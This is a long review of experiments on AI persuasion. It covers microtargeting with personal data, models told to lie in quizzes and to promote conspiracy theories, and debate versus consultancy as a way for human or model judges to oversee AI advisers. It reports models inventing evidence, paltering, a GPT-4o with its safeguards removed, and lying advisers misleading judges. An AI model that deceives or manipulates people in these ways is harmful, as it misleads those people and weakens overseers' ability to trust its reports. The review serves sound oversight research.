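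The same article gives a reason why experiments might underestimate AI. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on the real forum, its accounts reached about the 98th percentile. Some of the accounts used false identities, and one posed as a rape victim. The gap can't all be attributed to lying, because the first test measured rated quality and the second measured changed minds. Still, someone running a covert campaign could tell persuaders to lie about who they are, which an experiment with ethical approval could not do.

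## Tests of whether personal data makes arguments more persuasive

Campaigners have long tried to persuade more people by matching each message to its reader, a practice called microtargeting. Language models make this easy because they can write a new argument for every person whose details they have. The results of two prominent experiments seem to conflict on how much microtargeting helps. In the GPT-4 debate trial, the model clearly beat human debaters only when it had personal data about its opponent. In the 19-model study, personal data added an average of only 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points.

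### Three ways to use the data

In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly decided whether the persuader in each conversation would use data about the listener. The simplest method was to add the listener's rating of the issue from 0 to 100, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.

A second method was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, in this case persuasive conversations. About half of the conversations came with personal data. The data covered the rating and explanation, as well as the person's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and view of how important the issue was.

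In the third method, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a separate model, called a reward model, picked the one it predicted would change the listener's mind the most. The method was run both with and without the same personal data. The table shows what the data added in each group of conversations.

| Experiment | Models | Persuasion training | Gain from personal data (points) | 95% interval |
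|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, ten issues | Open | None | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| First, ten issues | Companies' own | None | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| First, wider set of issues | GPT-4o | None | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Second | Open | None | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| Second | Open | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Second | Open | Reward model | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| Second | Open | Both | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
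| Second | Companies' own | None | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| Second | Companies' own | Reward model | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| Third | Companies' own | None | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| Third | Companies' own | Reward model | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

None of the estimates reaches one point, although several of the intervals do. The differences between rows are no larger than chance would produce, and this includes the reward model's apparent advantage over other methods for open models. A standard test that compares the spread of the eleven estimates with the spread their standard errors predict gives 10.0, and it would give about 10 on average if the true gain were the same in every row.

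The average of the rows, with more weight on the more precise ones, is the overall gain of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). Personal data therefore seems to help, but it makes the AI only about 5% more persuasive. Instructing the model to supply a lot of information added 2.29 points, about five times as much, and didn't require knowing anything about the listener. A campaign could do both, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even a small gain can matter when a persuader talks to very many people.

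### What the GPT-4 trial compared

The significant result in the GPT-4 trial came from comparing GPT-4 that had personal data to humans who didn't, so both the debater and the data differed. To find out what the data added, we need to compare GPT-4 with and without it.

It is tempting to work this out from how each version did against humans. GPT-4 with the data was significantly more persuasive than a human (odds 81.2% higher) and GPT-4 without it was not (21.9% higher), so the data seems to have mattered. But an estimate is significant if it is far enough from zero given its margin of error. Two estimates can lie on either side of that threshold without differing significantly from each other. Dividing one odds ratio by the other gives the comparison we need:

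$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} = 1.487.$$

The odds of greater agreement were 48.7% higher when GPT-4 had personal data than when it did not, with an interval of −2.9% to +127.6% in Salvi and colleagues' correction. On the measure used for the trial's headline percentage, GPT-4 with the data would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without it in about 60% of untied pairs, with an interval of 49% to 69%.

This result is weak evidence that the data helped, but it doesn't show that the data made no difference. With 150 debates in each of these conditions, the trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of this size. It would have needed roughly 350 per condition for an 80% chance.

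The corrected article still claims that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. Having this information raised the odds by 48.7% for GPT-4 and lowered them by 15.7% for humans. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a P value of about 0.05 for the difference between these changes, so the evidence for this claim is also borderline.

Salvi and colleagues were puzzled that GPT-4's arguments showed no meaningful differences in style with and without personal data. They suggested that GPT-4 used the data to choose which issues to raise. That may be right, but the difference in persuasion is no longer significant, so there may be less to explain.

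*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), dated a month after the correction, still repeats the misreading. It gives 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data and describes a consensus that personalization is decisive. Every model in its experiment produces personalized messages, so the experiment cannot measure what personalization adds.

### Tests with written messages

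Before the 19-model study, Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested tailored messages in an experiment published in 2024. GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues for 8,587 people, tailoring some of them to demographic and political details that the recipients had supplied. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and untailored ones by 6.20 (P = 0.226). Based on the P value, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from tailoring is about −3.6 to +0.9 points, which is consistent with the small gain in the 19-model study but not with a gain of several points.

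In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested product advertisements, political appeals and health messages that ChatGPT wrote to match people's personality, political orientation or moral values. In seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages influenced attitudes and intended behaviour more than unpersonalized messages did. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had ChatGPT rewrite political advertisements to suit different personality traits. According to Salvi and colleagues, the tailored versions were slightly more persuasive than the generic ones.

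Personality may be more useful to a persuader than age or party, or advertisements may be easier to tailor than political arguments. A phone has many selling points, and buyers want different things from it, whereas the best argument for raising the pension age may be much the same for everyone.

Evidence on donations is also mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of written appeals. Personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. The paper suggests that writers and readers were better matched in the second study. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An experiment that compares matched messages only with mismatched ones, and not with generic ones, will therefore overstate how much personalization helps.

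*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments that varied an AI's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about charitable giving. These changes affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

The 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel combined comparisons between language models and humans. Like the headline result of the GPT-4 trial, these comparisons can't separate the effect of personal data from the ability of the model, and pooling them doesn't solve this problem.

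### The experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich researchers who secretly posted AI arguments on Reddit also tested whether personal data made those arguments more persuasive. Their experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on the forum r/changemyview, where people who post an opinion award a "delta" to any reply that changes it.

The researchers' accounts posted three kinds of AI-written reply. Generic replies used only the post. For personalized replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier Reddit activity. Community-styled replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

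In the researchers' draft, personalized replies earned deltas about 18% of the time, generic ones about 17% and community-styled ones about 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary users' comments. The estimated effect of personal data is the difference between personalized and generic replies, which was one percentage point. The analysis covered fewer than 500 posts, so the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points either way, and personalization could have helped considerably or done some harm.

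Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators made it public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers then decided not to publish their results.

The findings therefore never went through peer review, and outsiders can judge them only from a short draft. The comparison with humans is especially doubtful, because ordinary users choose which posts to answer and may reply quickly without seriously trying to persuade, while some of the AI accounts used false identities. The comparison between personalized and generic replies is sounder, because the researchers chose the type of reply at random, but it is too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

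### Why the results differ

Tailoring can only help if different people respond best to different arguments. Let $\tau_i(m)$ be how far argument $m$ moves person $i$. The most that tailoring can add is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\max_m \tau_i(m)\big] - \max_m \mathbb{E}_i\big[\tau_i(m)\big],$$

which is the average effect of giving each person their own best argument, minus the effect of giving everyone the argument that works best on average. If the same argument is best for everyone, $G$ is zero, however much the persuader knows about them.

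Suppose there are two equally common kinds of listener. An argument about fairness moves the first kind 10 points and the second 8, while an argument about cost moves the first 7 and the second 9. The fairness argument therefore moves listeners 9 points on average. Giving each listener the more effective argument for them raises the average to 9.5, while giving each the less effective one lowers it to 7.5. A persuader that tailors every argument must identify the listener's type correctly at least 75% of the time to do as well as one that uses the fairness argument on everyone.

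The example shows that tailoring can add very little and that false personalization can do harm. It also suggests that demographic data might be of limited use because age and party only roughly predict which argument will convince a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that people don't differ much in how they respond to different messages.

Personal data gives the persuader information about the listener but not about the proposition, so it could help the wrong side as much as the right one. If it increases the shift in listeners' views equally for both sides, persuasiveness rises and truth advantage stays the same. These experiments can't test whether it does because they used questions without a known answer.

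Much of the apparent conflict between the GPT-4 trial and the 19-model study comes from their baselines. The trial's 81.2% is an advantage over humans, while the study's 0.43 points is an advantage over the same AI without personal data. Sample size may explain much of the rest. The trial's estimate of the gain from personal data was 48.7%. The interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so a gain close to zero is within it, though near the bottom. Small trials often produce estimates far from the true value, so the larger study deserves more weight.

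The amount of data is a less likely explanation. In the debate trial, GPT-4 had only its opponent's six survey answers. In the 19-model study, the persuaders had the listener's own reasons for their opinion, which should be more useful in an argument, and some methods added nine more facts. Salvi and colleagues expected personality traits and moral values to produce stronger effects. The 19-model study didn't test these, so they might still make a larger difference in conversation.

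The age of the model cannot explain the disagreement either. Hackenburg and Margetts also used GPT-4 and found no benefit from tailoring. In the third experiment of the 19-model study, which used the newest models, the gains were 0.77 and 0.35 points, and both were compatible with the overall average.

An AI that starts without personal data can also learn about the listener as they talk. If someone objects that a policy would hurt small businesses, that objection is more useful to the AI than the person's age. Conversations in the 19-model study lasted seven turns on average, so models without personal data had several chances to adapt, which would make that data less valuable. GPT-4 had fewer chances in the three short stages of the debate trial, and its instructions were not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first.

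This could explain why data seemed to help more in the debate trial, but it fits the results for written messages less well. A persuader can't adapt within a single message, so personal data should be especially valuable there, yet Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain. In 2025, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raised the possibility that longer conversations instead make personal data more useful, by giving the persuader more opportunities to apply it. An experiment could test both ideas by randomly varying the length of the conversation and access to the data. If what the AI learns in conversation replaces personal data, the data should help most in the shortest conversations.

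## One persuader on questions with a known answer

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuaders in a quiz with 1,242 people in the United States, so they could mark every answer right or wrong. Quiz takers chose between two answers to each question while a partner tried to persuade them to pick one. The partner was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. Claude persuaded quiz takers to choose its answer more often than the human persuaders did, and the people it talked to answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

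### How the quiz worked

Each quiz had ten questions, drawn from three sets of 18. Trivia questions were true-or-false statements, such as the claim that Charles Darwin's ship was called the Beagle. Illusion questions offered a real answer and an invented one, for example whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*. Forecasting questions asked what would happen in two weeks, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher.

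Of the 888 quiz takers, 354 had a human partner, 354 had Claude and 180 worked alone. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer the quiz taker toward the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They had up to three minutes per question, and each side had to write at least two messages.

Liu and colleagues paid a £5 fee, plus £10 bonuses to the 50 most persuasive humans and the 50 most accurate quiz takers with partners. About one in seven human persuaders won a bonus, so they had an incentive, but a much weaker one than the elite debaters had. The human persuaders were also ordinary people with no time to prepare.

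Claude's instructions described lying as part of the game. When it had to argue that Darwin's ship was not the Beagle, it told a quiz taker that Darwin sailed on the Endeavour and Captain Cook on the Beagle, swapping the two men's ships. A human persuader with the same task said the ship was the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog.

### Compliance and accuracy

When Claude argued for the correct answer, quiz takers gave that answer 88.61% of the time, compared with 85.13% when a human did. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, they gave the wrong answer 45.67% of the time, compared with 35.36% when a human did. Both differences were statistically significant.

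A quiz taker who resists a deceptive persuader has only the correct answer left to choose. With half the questions tagged each way, these compliance rates therefore imply an accuracy of

$$\frac{88.61 + (100 - 45.67)}{2} = 71.5\% \text{ with Claude}, \qquad \frac{85.13 + (100 - 35.36)}{2} = 74.9\% \text{ with humans}.$$

On this calculation, the more persuasive party left people 3.4 points less accurate, with a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points either way.

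But the calculation assumes that compliance measures correct answers, which wasn't true for the forecasts. Nobody knew the outcomes during the quiz, so Liu and colleagues gave persuaders the trend over the previous two weeks. When scoring compliance, they treated the answer that continued the trend as correct. To score accuracy, they waited two weeks and checked what had happened. The trend was right for 14 of the 18 forecasts, so a few "truthful" persuaders steered people toward a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy based on the actual outcomes, and the average assumes an even split of truthful and deceptive questions.

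| Quiz takers | Accuracy, truthful persuader | Accuracy, deceptive persuader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| With a human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Alone | | | 70.2% |

Here the gap between Claude and the human persuaders is less than 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The same is true of the gap between Claude's quiz takers and people who worked alone.

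Leaving out the forecasts makes the gap larger again. On trivia and illusion questions, the compliance rates imply an accuracy of 77.0% with Claude and 80.8% with humans. The accuracy scores for the same questions show a smaller gap of about 2 points. The two measures should agree on questions with a settled answer, but they may differ because of how the researchers handled questions that people left blank. Claude's quiz takers were less accurate in every version of the calculation, by between 1 and 4 points, and the strength of the evidence that the gap is real depends on which version is used.

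### Answers people would have given anyway

Raw compliance overstates every persuader's effectiveness. People were right about 70% of the time on their own, so a partner who typed nothing useful would still have had a truthful compliance rate of about 70% and a deceptive rate of about 30%. That 40-point difference would look like a very large truth advantage.

Using the people who worked alone as the baseline removes this problem. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when it was deceptive. Human persuaders shifted accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. Truth advantage, the gain from truthful persuasion minus the loss from deceptive persuasion, was −2.9 points for Claude and zero for humans. These figures may still be too high, because people working alone could move on after 20 seconds, while everyone else had to spend at least two minutes on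 each question. The extra time may have helped those participants answer correctly.

Starting accuracy also limits how much a persuader can change. When 70% of people are right to begin with, a truthful persuader can raise accuracy by at most 30 points, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to 70. Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers and changed about 22% of the right ones to wrong. The sign of its truth advantage depends on how hard the quiz is. When Liu and colleagues excluded the 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly on their own, Claude's effects became +15.3 points when truthful and −10.9 when deceptive, and its truth advantage changed from slightly negative to +4.4 points.

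Claude's lead over humans was still much larger on the deceptive side after this change, at 9.7 points compared with 2.7 on the truthful side. The ceiling could explain most of that difference too, because the same increase in odds adds fewer points to a rate above 80% than to a rate near 40%. Claude's lead in odds was similar in both directions (54% higher than a human's when truthful, 64% when deceptive). Claude seems to have been a better persuader in general, and this removed more right answers than it added because most people started out right.

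The result also depends on the even split between truth and lies. If the effects stayed the same, Claude's quiz takers would overtake those with human partners once Claude was truthful on more than about 62% of the questions. An ordinary assistant not trying to deceive anyone would presumably answer questions like the one about Darwin's ship correctly far more often than that.

### Growing resistance to Claude

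On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than with humans. It then fell by about one point per question, while compliance with humans stayed level. Most of the fall came from questions on which Claude was lying, where compliance dropped by 1.58 points per question. When Claude told the truth, the drop was 0.45 points per question, which could be due to chance.

If these straight-line trends are right, accuracy with Claude (inferred from compliance) rose from about 69% on the first question to 74% on the last, close to the 75% with human partners. So a longer quiz might have erased the difference.

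People apparently learned to follow Claude's advice less often after catching it in a lie. Quiz takers received the correct answers only at the end, so they could recognize a lie only if they already knew better. Liu and colleagues looked for cases in which someone remained at least 80% confident in the correct answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. After such a case, compliance with Claude was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Sceptical or knowledgeable people would be more likely to have such an experience, which could produce a gap without any learning. But the same selection should have occurred with human persuaders, and compliance with them was almost the same after such a case (59.1%) as otherwise (60.0%).

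Recognizing the partner as an AI is a less likely explanation. About 91% of Claude's partners identified it correctly, but about half the people with human partners also thought they were talking to an AI, and they complied as much as the other half.

### The follow-up with DeepSeek

In a second experiment, 374 people had the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 as their partner, while 185 worked alone. Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracies, some of which were real. They had no new human group, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment on the trivia and illusion questions that appeared in both quizzes.

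DeepSeek beat the humans only at deception, with a compliance rate of 34.7% compared with their 28.2%. In truthful persuasion, its compliance rate of 91.9% was not significantly higher than theirs (89.8%), but both rates were near the 100% maximum, which left little room for a difference.

The comparison with people working alone is more informative because it was randomized. People working alone were right 75.3% of the time. A truthful DeepSeek raised this to 83.6% and a deceptive one lowered it to 57.8%. The average of the two is 70.7%, which is 4.6 points lower than working alone. Chance would not easily produce a gap that large, so this is better evidence than the Claude experiment that an adviser that lies half the time is worse than no adviser. However, DeepSeek's quiz takers also started with higher accuracy than Claude's, so they had more right answers to lose.

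### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A false belief that someone has held for years may be harder to change than one about Darwin's ship, which few people care much about. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory in their own words and explain what made it convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it, while a control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated.

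Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, so someone who began at 80 out of 100 would typically end near 64. *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, an article in Slovenian by the same researchers for general readers, reports that the three rounds of conversation took 8.4 minutes on average and that about a quarter of participants no longer believed the theory afterwards. The effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

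In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern. Phelan's news release, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September, and the errors don't seem to have affected the conclusion. The main analysis now covers 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the effect is still about 20% and still present after two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments.

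The study measured persuasion only toward the truth. It shows that an AI can move believers in that direction, but the same AI might have moved them just as far the other way, so the result gives no estimate of truth advantage.

### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. An automated check with web search rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the side against the theory was nearly always correct.

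The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed almost all safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only true claims, and the fourth tested newer models. The AI had explicit permission to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The truth advantage in the table is the fall minus the rise, and the last column shows how many of the AI's claims in favour of the theory were false.

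| Model | Fall in belief when arguing against | Rise in belief when arguing for | Truth advantage | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, true claims only | 11.0 | 4.6 | +6.4 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | +9.2 | 88.6% |
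| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 | 82.1% |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive on the true and false sides. Claude did better on the false side and Gemini on the true side, and both gaps are a little larger than chance would easily produce. Among the three newer models, those that made fewer false claims were more successful at promoting conspiracies. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that inventing more evidence makes a persuader more effective.

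In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one, a difference the averages don't show. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. The limits of the scale could explain part of the difference, since average belief started at 55, and a person at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

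There was no control group without persuasion, because similar earlier experiments had found that beliefs barely changed in such groups. If people's belief in a theory did fall slightly after they thought about it, the truth advantages in the table would be too high.

### Telling the model to use only true claims

The truth-only instruction cut GPT-4o's success at promoting conspiracy theories by almost two thirds and had no detectable effect on its success at opposing them. In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory by laying out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it was less convincing than without the instruction.

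We estimate that about 4 of the 7.3 lost points came from weaker arguments and about 3 from the model changing sides. For the overall rise to be 4.6 points, the conversations in which GPT-4o followed its instructions must have raised belief by about 7.8 points, compared with 11.9 for the ordinary model. This estimate compares people from separate experiments, but the difference between the two sides within the third experiment rests on random assignment and is well established.

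A rise of 7.8 points from mostly true claims is still large. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them innocent, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, a persuader could make an imaginary plot sound more plausible by mentioning that the CIA did test LSD on unwitting people. Checking each claim separately would not reveal that such an argument is misleading.

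GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the final experiment, was allowed to lie but mostly didn't. When told to promote a theory, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Average belief fell by 14.0 points. Its listeners heard very few lies because the model often would not argue for the side it was given. They were no better at spotting lies than the other models' listeners.

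### Corrections and social media posts

After the measurements, everyone assigned to hear the case for a theory read a warning that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the transcript and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour had risen from 49 to 99, then fell to 10.

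This is encouraging, but few people who read propaganda get a personal rebuttal minutes later, along with a notice that they were deceived. The effect of the notice by itself is also unclear. And because Costello and colleagues could not ethically leave people misinformed, nobody knows whether the false beliefs would have lasted two months, as the corrected ones did in 2024.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to post it. After hearing the case against a theory, the share of participants who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. The case for a theory raised that share by only 4 to 9 points with Claude, Gemini and Grok, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Truth therefore had a clear advantage in what people were willing to say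 publicly, even with models where it had no advantage in what they believed. People may hold back a belief they have just acquired from a chatbot because they worry about looking foolish.

### A listener with no one to object

When an AI will lie, arguing for the correct answer gives it little reliable advantage with a lone listener. Estimates of the advantage range from about −6 to +9 points, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. The advantage was larger when the model was reluctant to mislead, but that reflects the model's training and instructions more than the audience.

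The quiz was a form of consultancy, and people did no better with Claude as their adviser than with none. Debate would be worth using only if people did better with it than with a single adviser or no adviser.

An opponent might have helped quiz takers when Claude argued for a wrong answer. One sentence about Captain Cook would have exposed Claude's story about the Endeavour, and quiz takers were not allowed to look it up themselves. On the other half of the questions, Claude argued for the correct answer, so the opponent would have had to lie and might have talked people out of it.

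Of everything in these experiments, the corrective conversations come closest to testing this. In the fourth experiment, people who had been talked out of a theory also had a corrective conversation, and they still disbelieved the theory afterward, whereas belief that came from false claims collapsed. But the second AI was always honest and had seen the first AI's secret instructions, and the first AI could not reply. In a debate, the first AI would have defended its story, and the listener would have had to choose between two confident accounts.

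## Two debaters and a judge on questions with a known answer

Several experiments have tested how well a judge picks the correct answer after hearing two debaters. Most use a reading test in which the debaters have read a story that the judge hasn't. This imitates the 2018 debate proposal, in which AI debaters know more than their human judge. In the best-known of these experiments, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but when judges heard from only one adviser, they became less accurate as that adviser became more persuasive.

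### The reading test

The questions usually come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers use its science fiction stories because a judge is unlikely to know an obscure story from the 1950s. They keep questions that people answered correctly with unlimited reading time but mostly got wrong after 45 seconds with the story. Of the four answers, they keep the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

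Each debater has the full story and gets one of the two answers to defend. They write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, then respond to each other over several rounds. When a debater quotes the story, software marks the quotation as verified only if it matches the text. The judge reads the arguments and quotations, but never the whole story, and then chooses an answer.

Researchers then compare the judge's accuracy in debate with that in consultancy, where the judge questions a single adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time. The adviser usually gets twice as many words per round as each debater, so the judge reads the same amount in both. Some experiments also test judges who see only the question and the two answers, or who can read the story.

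Verified quotations could favour the truth because the story limits what a liar can quote. Suppose a pilot turned back because she was short of fuel. A debater who has to argue that she lost her nerve can quote a line about her shaking hands, but can't quote one saying the tank was full, while the honest debater can quote the line about the fuel gauge. The liar in the 2018 experiment with images of digits faced a similar limit.

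Verifying quotations guards against invented evidence, but it doesn't prevent omissions. A lone adviser can quote the story's line about the shaking hands and leave out the one about the gauge, and every quotation will be genuine. An opponent with access to the same story can supply the missing line.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the value of quotations with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one.

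### Early results with human debaters

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write a convincing argument for each answer. Reading both arguments didn't help people who hadn't read the full text choose correctly. A follow-up by the same group, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

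Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with a more interactive format in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Nineteen people, including 12 from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could comment and ask questions in every round and decided when to stop. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (P = 0.04). The researchers estimated that someone who could read the story would score only about 92.5%, because a few questions were ambiguous or wrong.

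Judges earned the same hourly pay whatever they answered, but a leaderboard ranked them by their average score, where the score for each session was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

Here $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so judges who heard only one adviser would have scored better on average by saying 50% at the start. Extra rounds lowered their scores by only about 0.2 points. Much of the rest of their loss came from confidence in wrong answers, which this formula penalizes heavily.

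Lying consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from the consultant. In debates, the most common problem, at 46%, was that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. Each percentage comes from only about 25 cases, but the pattern fits the idea that an opponent makes it harder to mislead the judge by leaving out evidence. Michael and colleagues expected more skilled debaters to overlook less, but noted that the liars would improve too.

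Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, so an opponent added little protection. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the correct one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. It also repeated itself, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted.

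The extra rounds may not explain why these debates worked when the 2022 ones had not. Michael and colleagues did find that a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in debates came after a single round. But in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two, and in experiments by Khan and colleagues, model judges did best after only one or two rounds. The debaters' skill may have mattered more, or the judges' practice, since they learned the correct answer after every debate.

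### Selecting arguments that win

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and made some of them more persuasive with best-of-N. In each round, the debater writes N arguments. A second model, without access to the story, reads each one next to a placeholder reply from the opponent and estimates how likely it would be to choose that debater's answer. The argument with the highest estimate goes into the debate. The second model isn't given the correct answer, so the method selects only for persuasiveness.

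They created 20 debaters from four models, with different amounts of this selection or with a step in which a debater rewrote its argument after criticism. The debaters then played a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, arguing both sides of each question. Khan and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated $E_1$ beats one rated $E_2$ with probability

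$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Each debater also received separate ratings for defending correct and wrong answers, and the gap between the two ratings is a version of truth advantage in Elo points. Debaters with higher overall ratings had larger gaps, so more persuasive debaters gained more from defending the correct answer.

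As a result, when each debater argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debater had a higher rating. This was the outcome hoped for in the 2018 proposal. In the main comparison, with GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 arguments, the model judge was right 76% of the time, which by the formula above corresponds to an advantage of about 200 rating points for the correct side. The same judge scored 48% with no help, 54% with a lone adviser and 92.5% with the full story.

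Human judges did better than the model judge. Across 953 judgments by 21 trained judges, accuracy was 88% in debate and 78% in consultancy. People without help scored 60%, though on a separate set of 24 questions. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

In consultancy, by contrast, the model judge became less accurate as selection made advisers more persuasive, because selection improved lying advisers more than truthful ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained these models to argue well for correct answers, so they had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

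There is also an arithmetical reason why consultancy must eventually suffer. Let $a_T$ be the judge's accuracy with a truthful adviser and $a_F$ the accuracy with a lying one. If advisers lie half the time, the share of judges they win over, $w$, and the overall accuracy, $A$, are

$$w = \frac{a_T + (1 - a_F)}{2}, \qquad A = \frac{a_T + a_F}{2}.$$

Adding the two gives $A = a_T + \tfrac{1}{2} - w$. Since $a_T$ is at most 1, accuracy is at most $1.5 - w$. An adviser who persuades 90% of judges leaves them at most 60% accurate, and one who always succeeds leaves them at exactly 50%. Debate has no such ceiling, because when a debater argues against a copy of itself, one side's win is the other's loss, so greater persuasiveness can only change which side wins.

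### Persuasive, or just better at reading?

It is less certain that persuasiveness itself made the judges more accurate. The choice of underlying model affected a debater's rating more than anything else, and a stronger model presumably understands the story better as well as arguing better. Selecting among a single model's arguments also raised accuracy, which is more convincing evidence that persuasiveness helped. But the selected arguments contained more verified quotations, so the winning arguments may have been persuasive largely because they had better evidence.

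In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said that quotations mostly decided their answers. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

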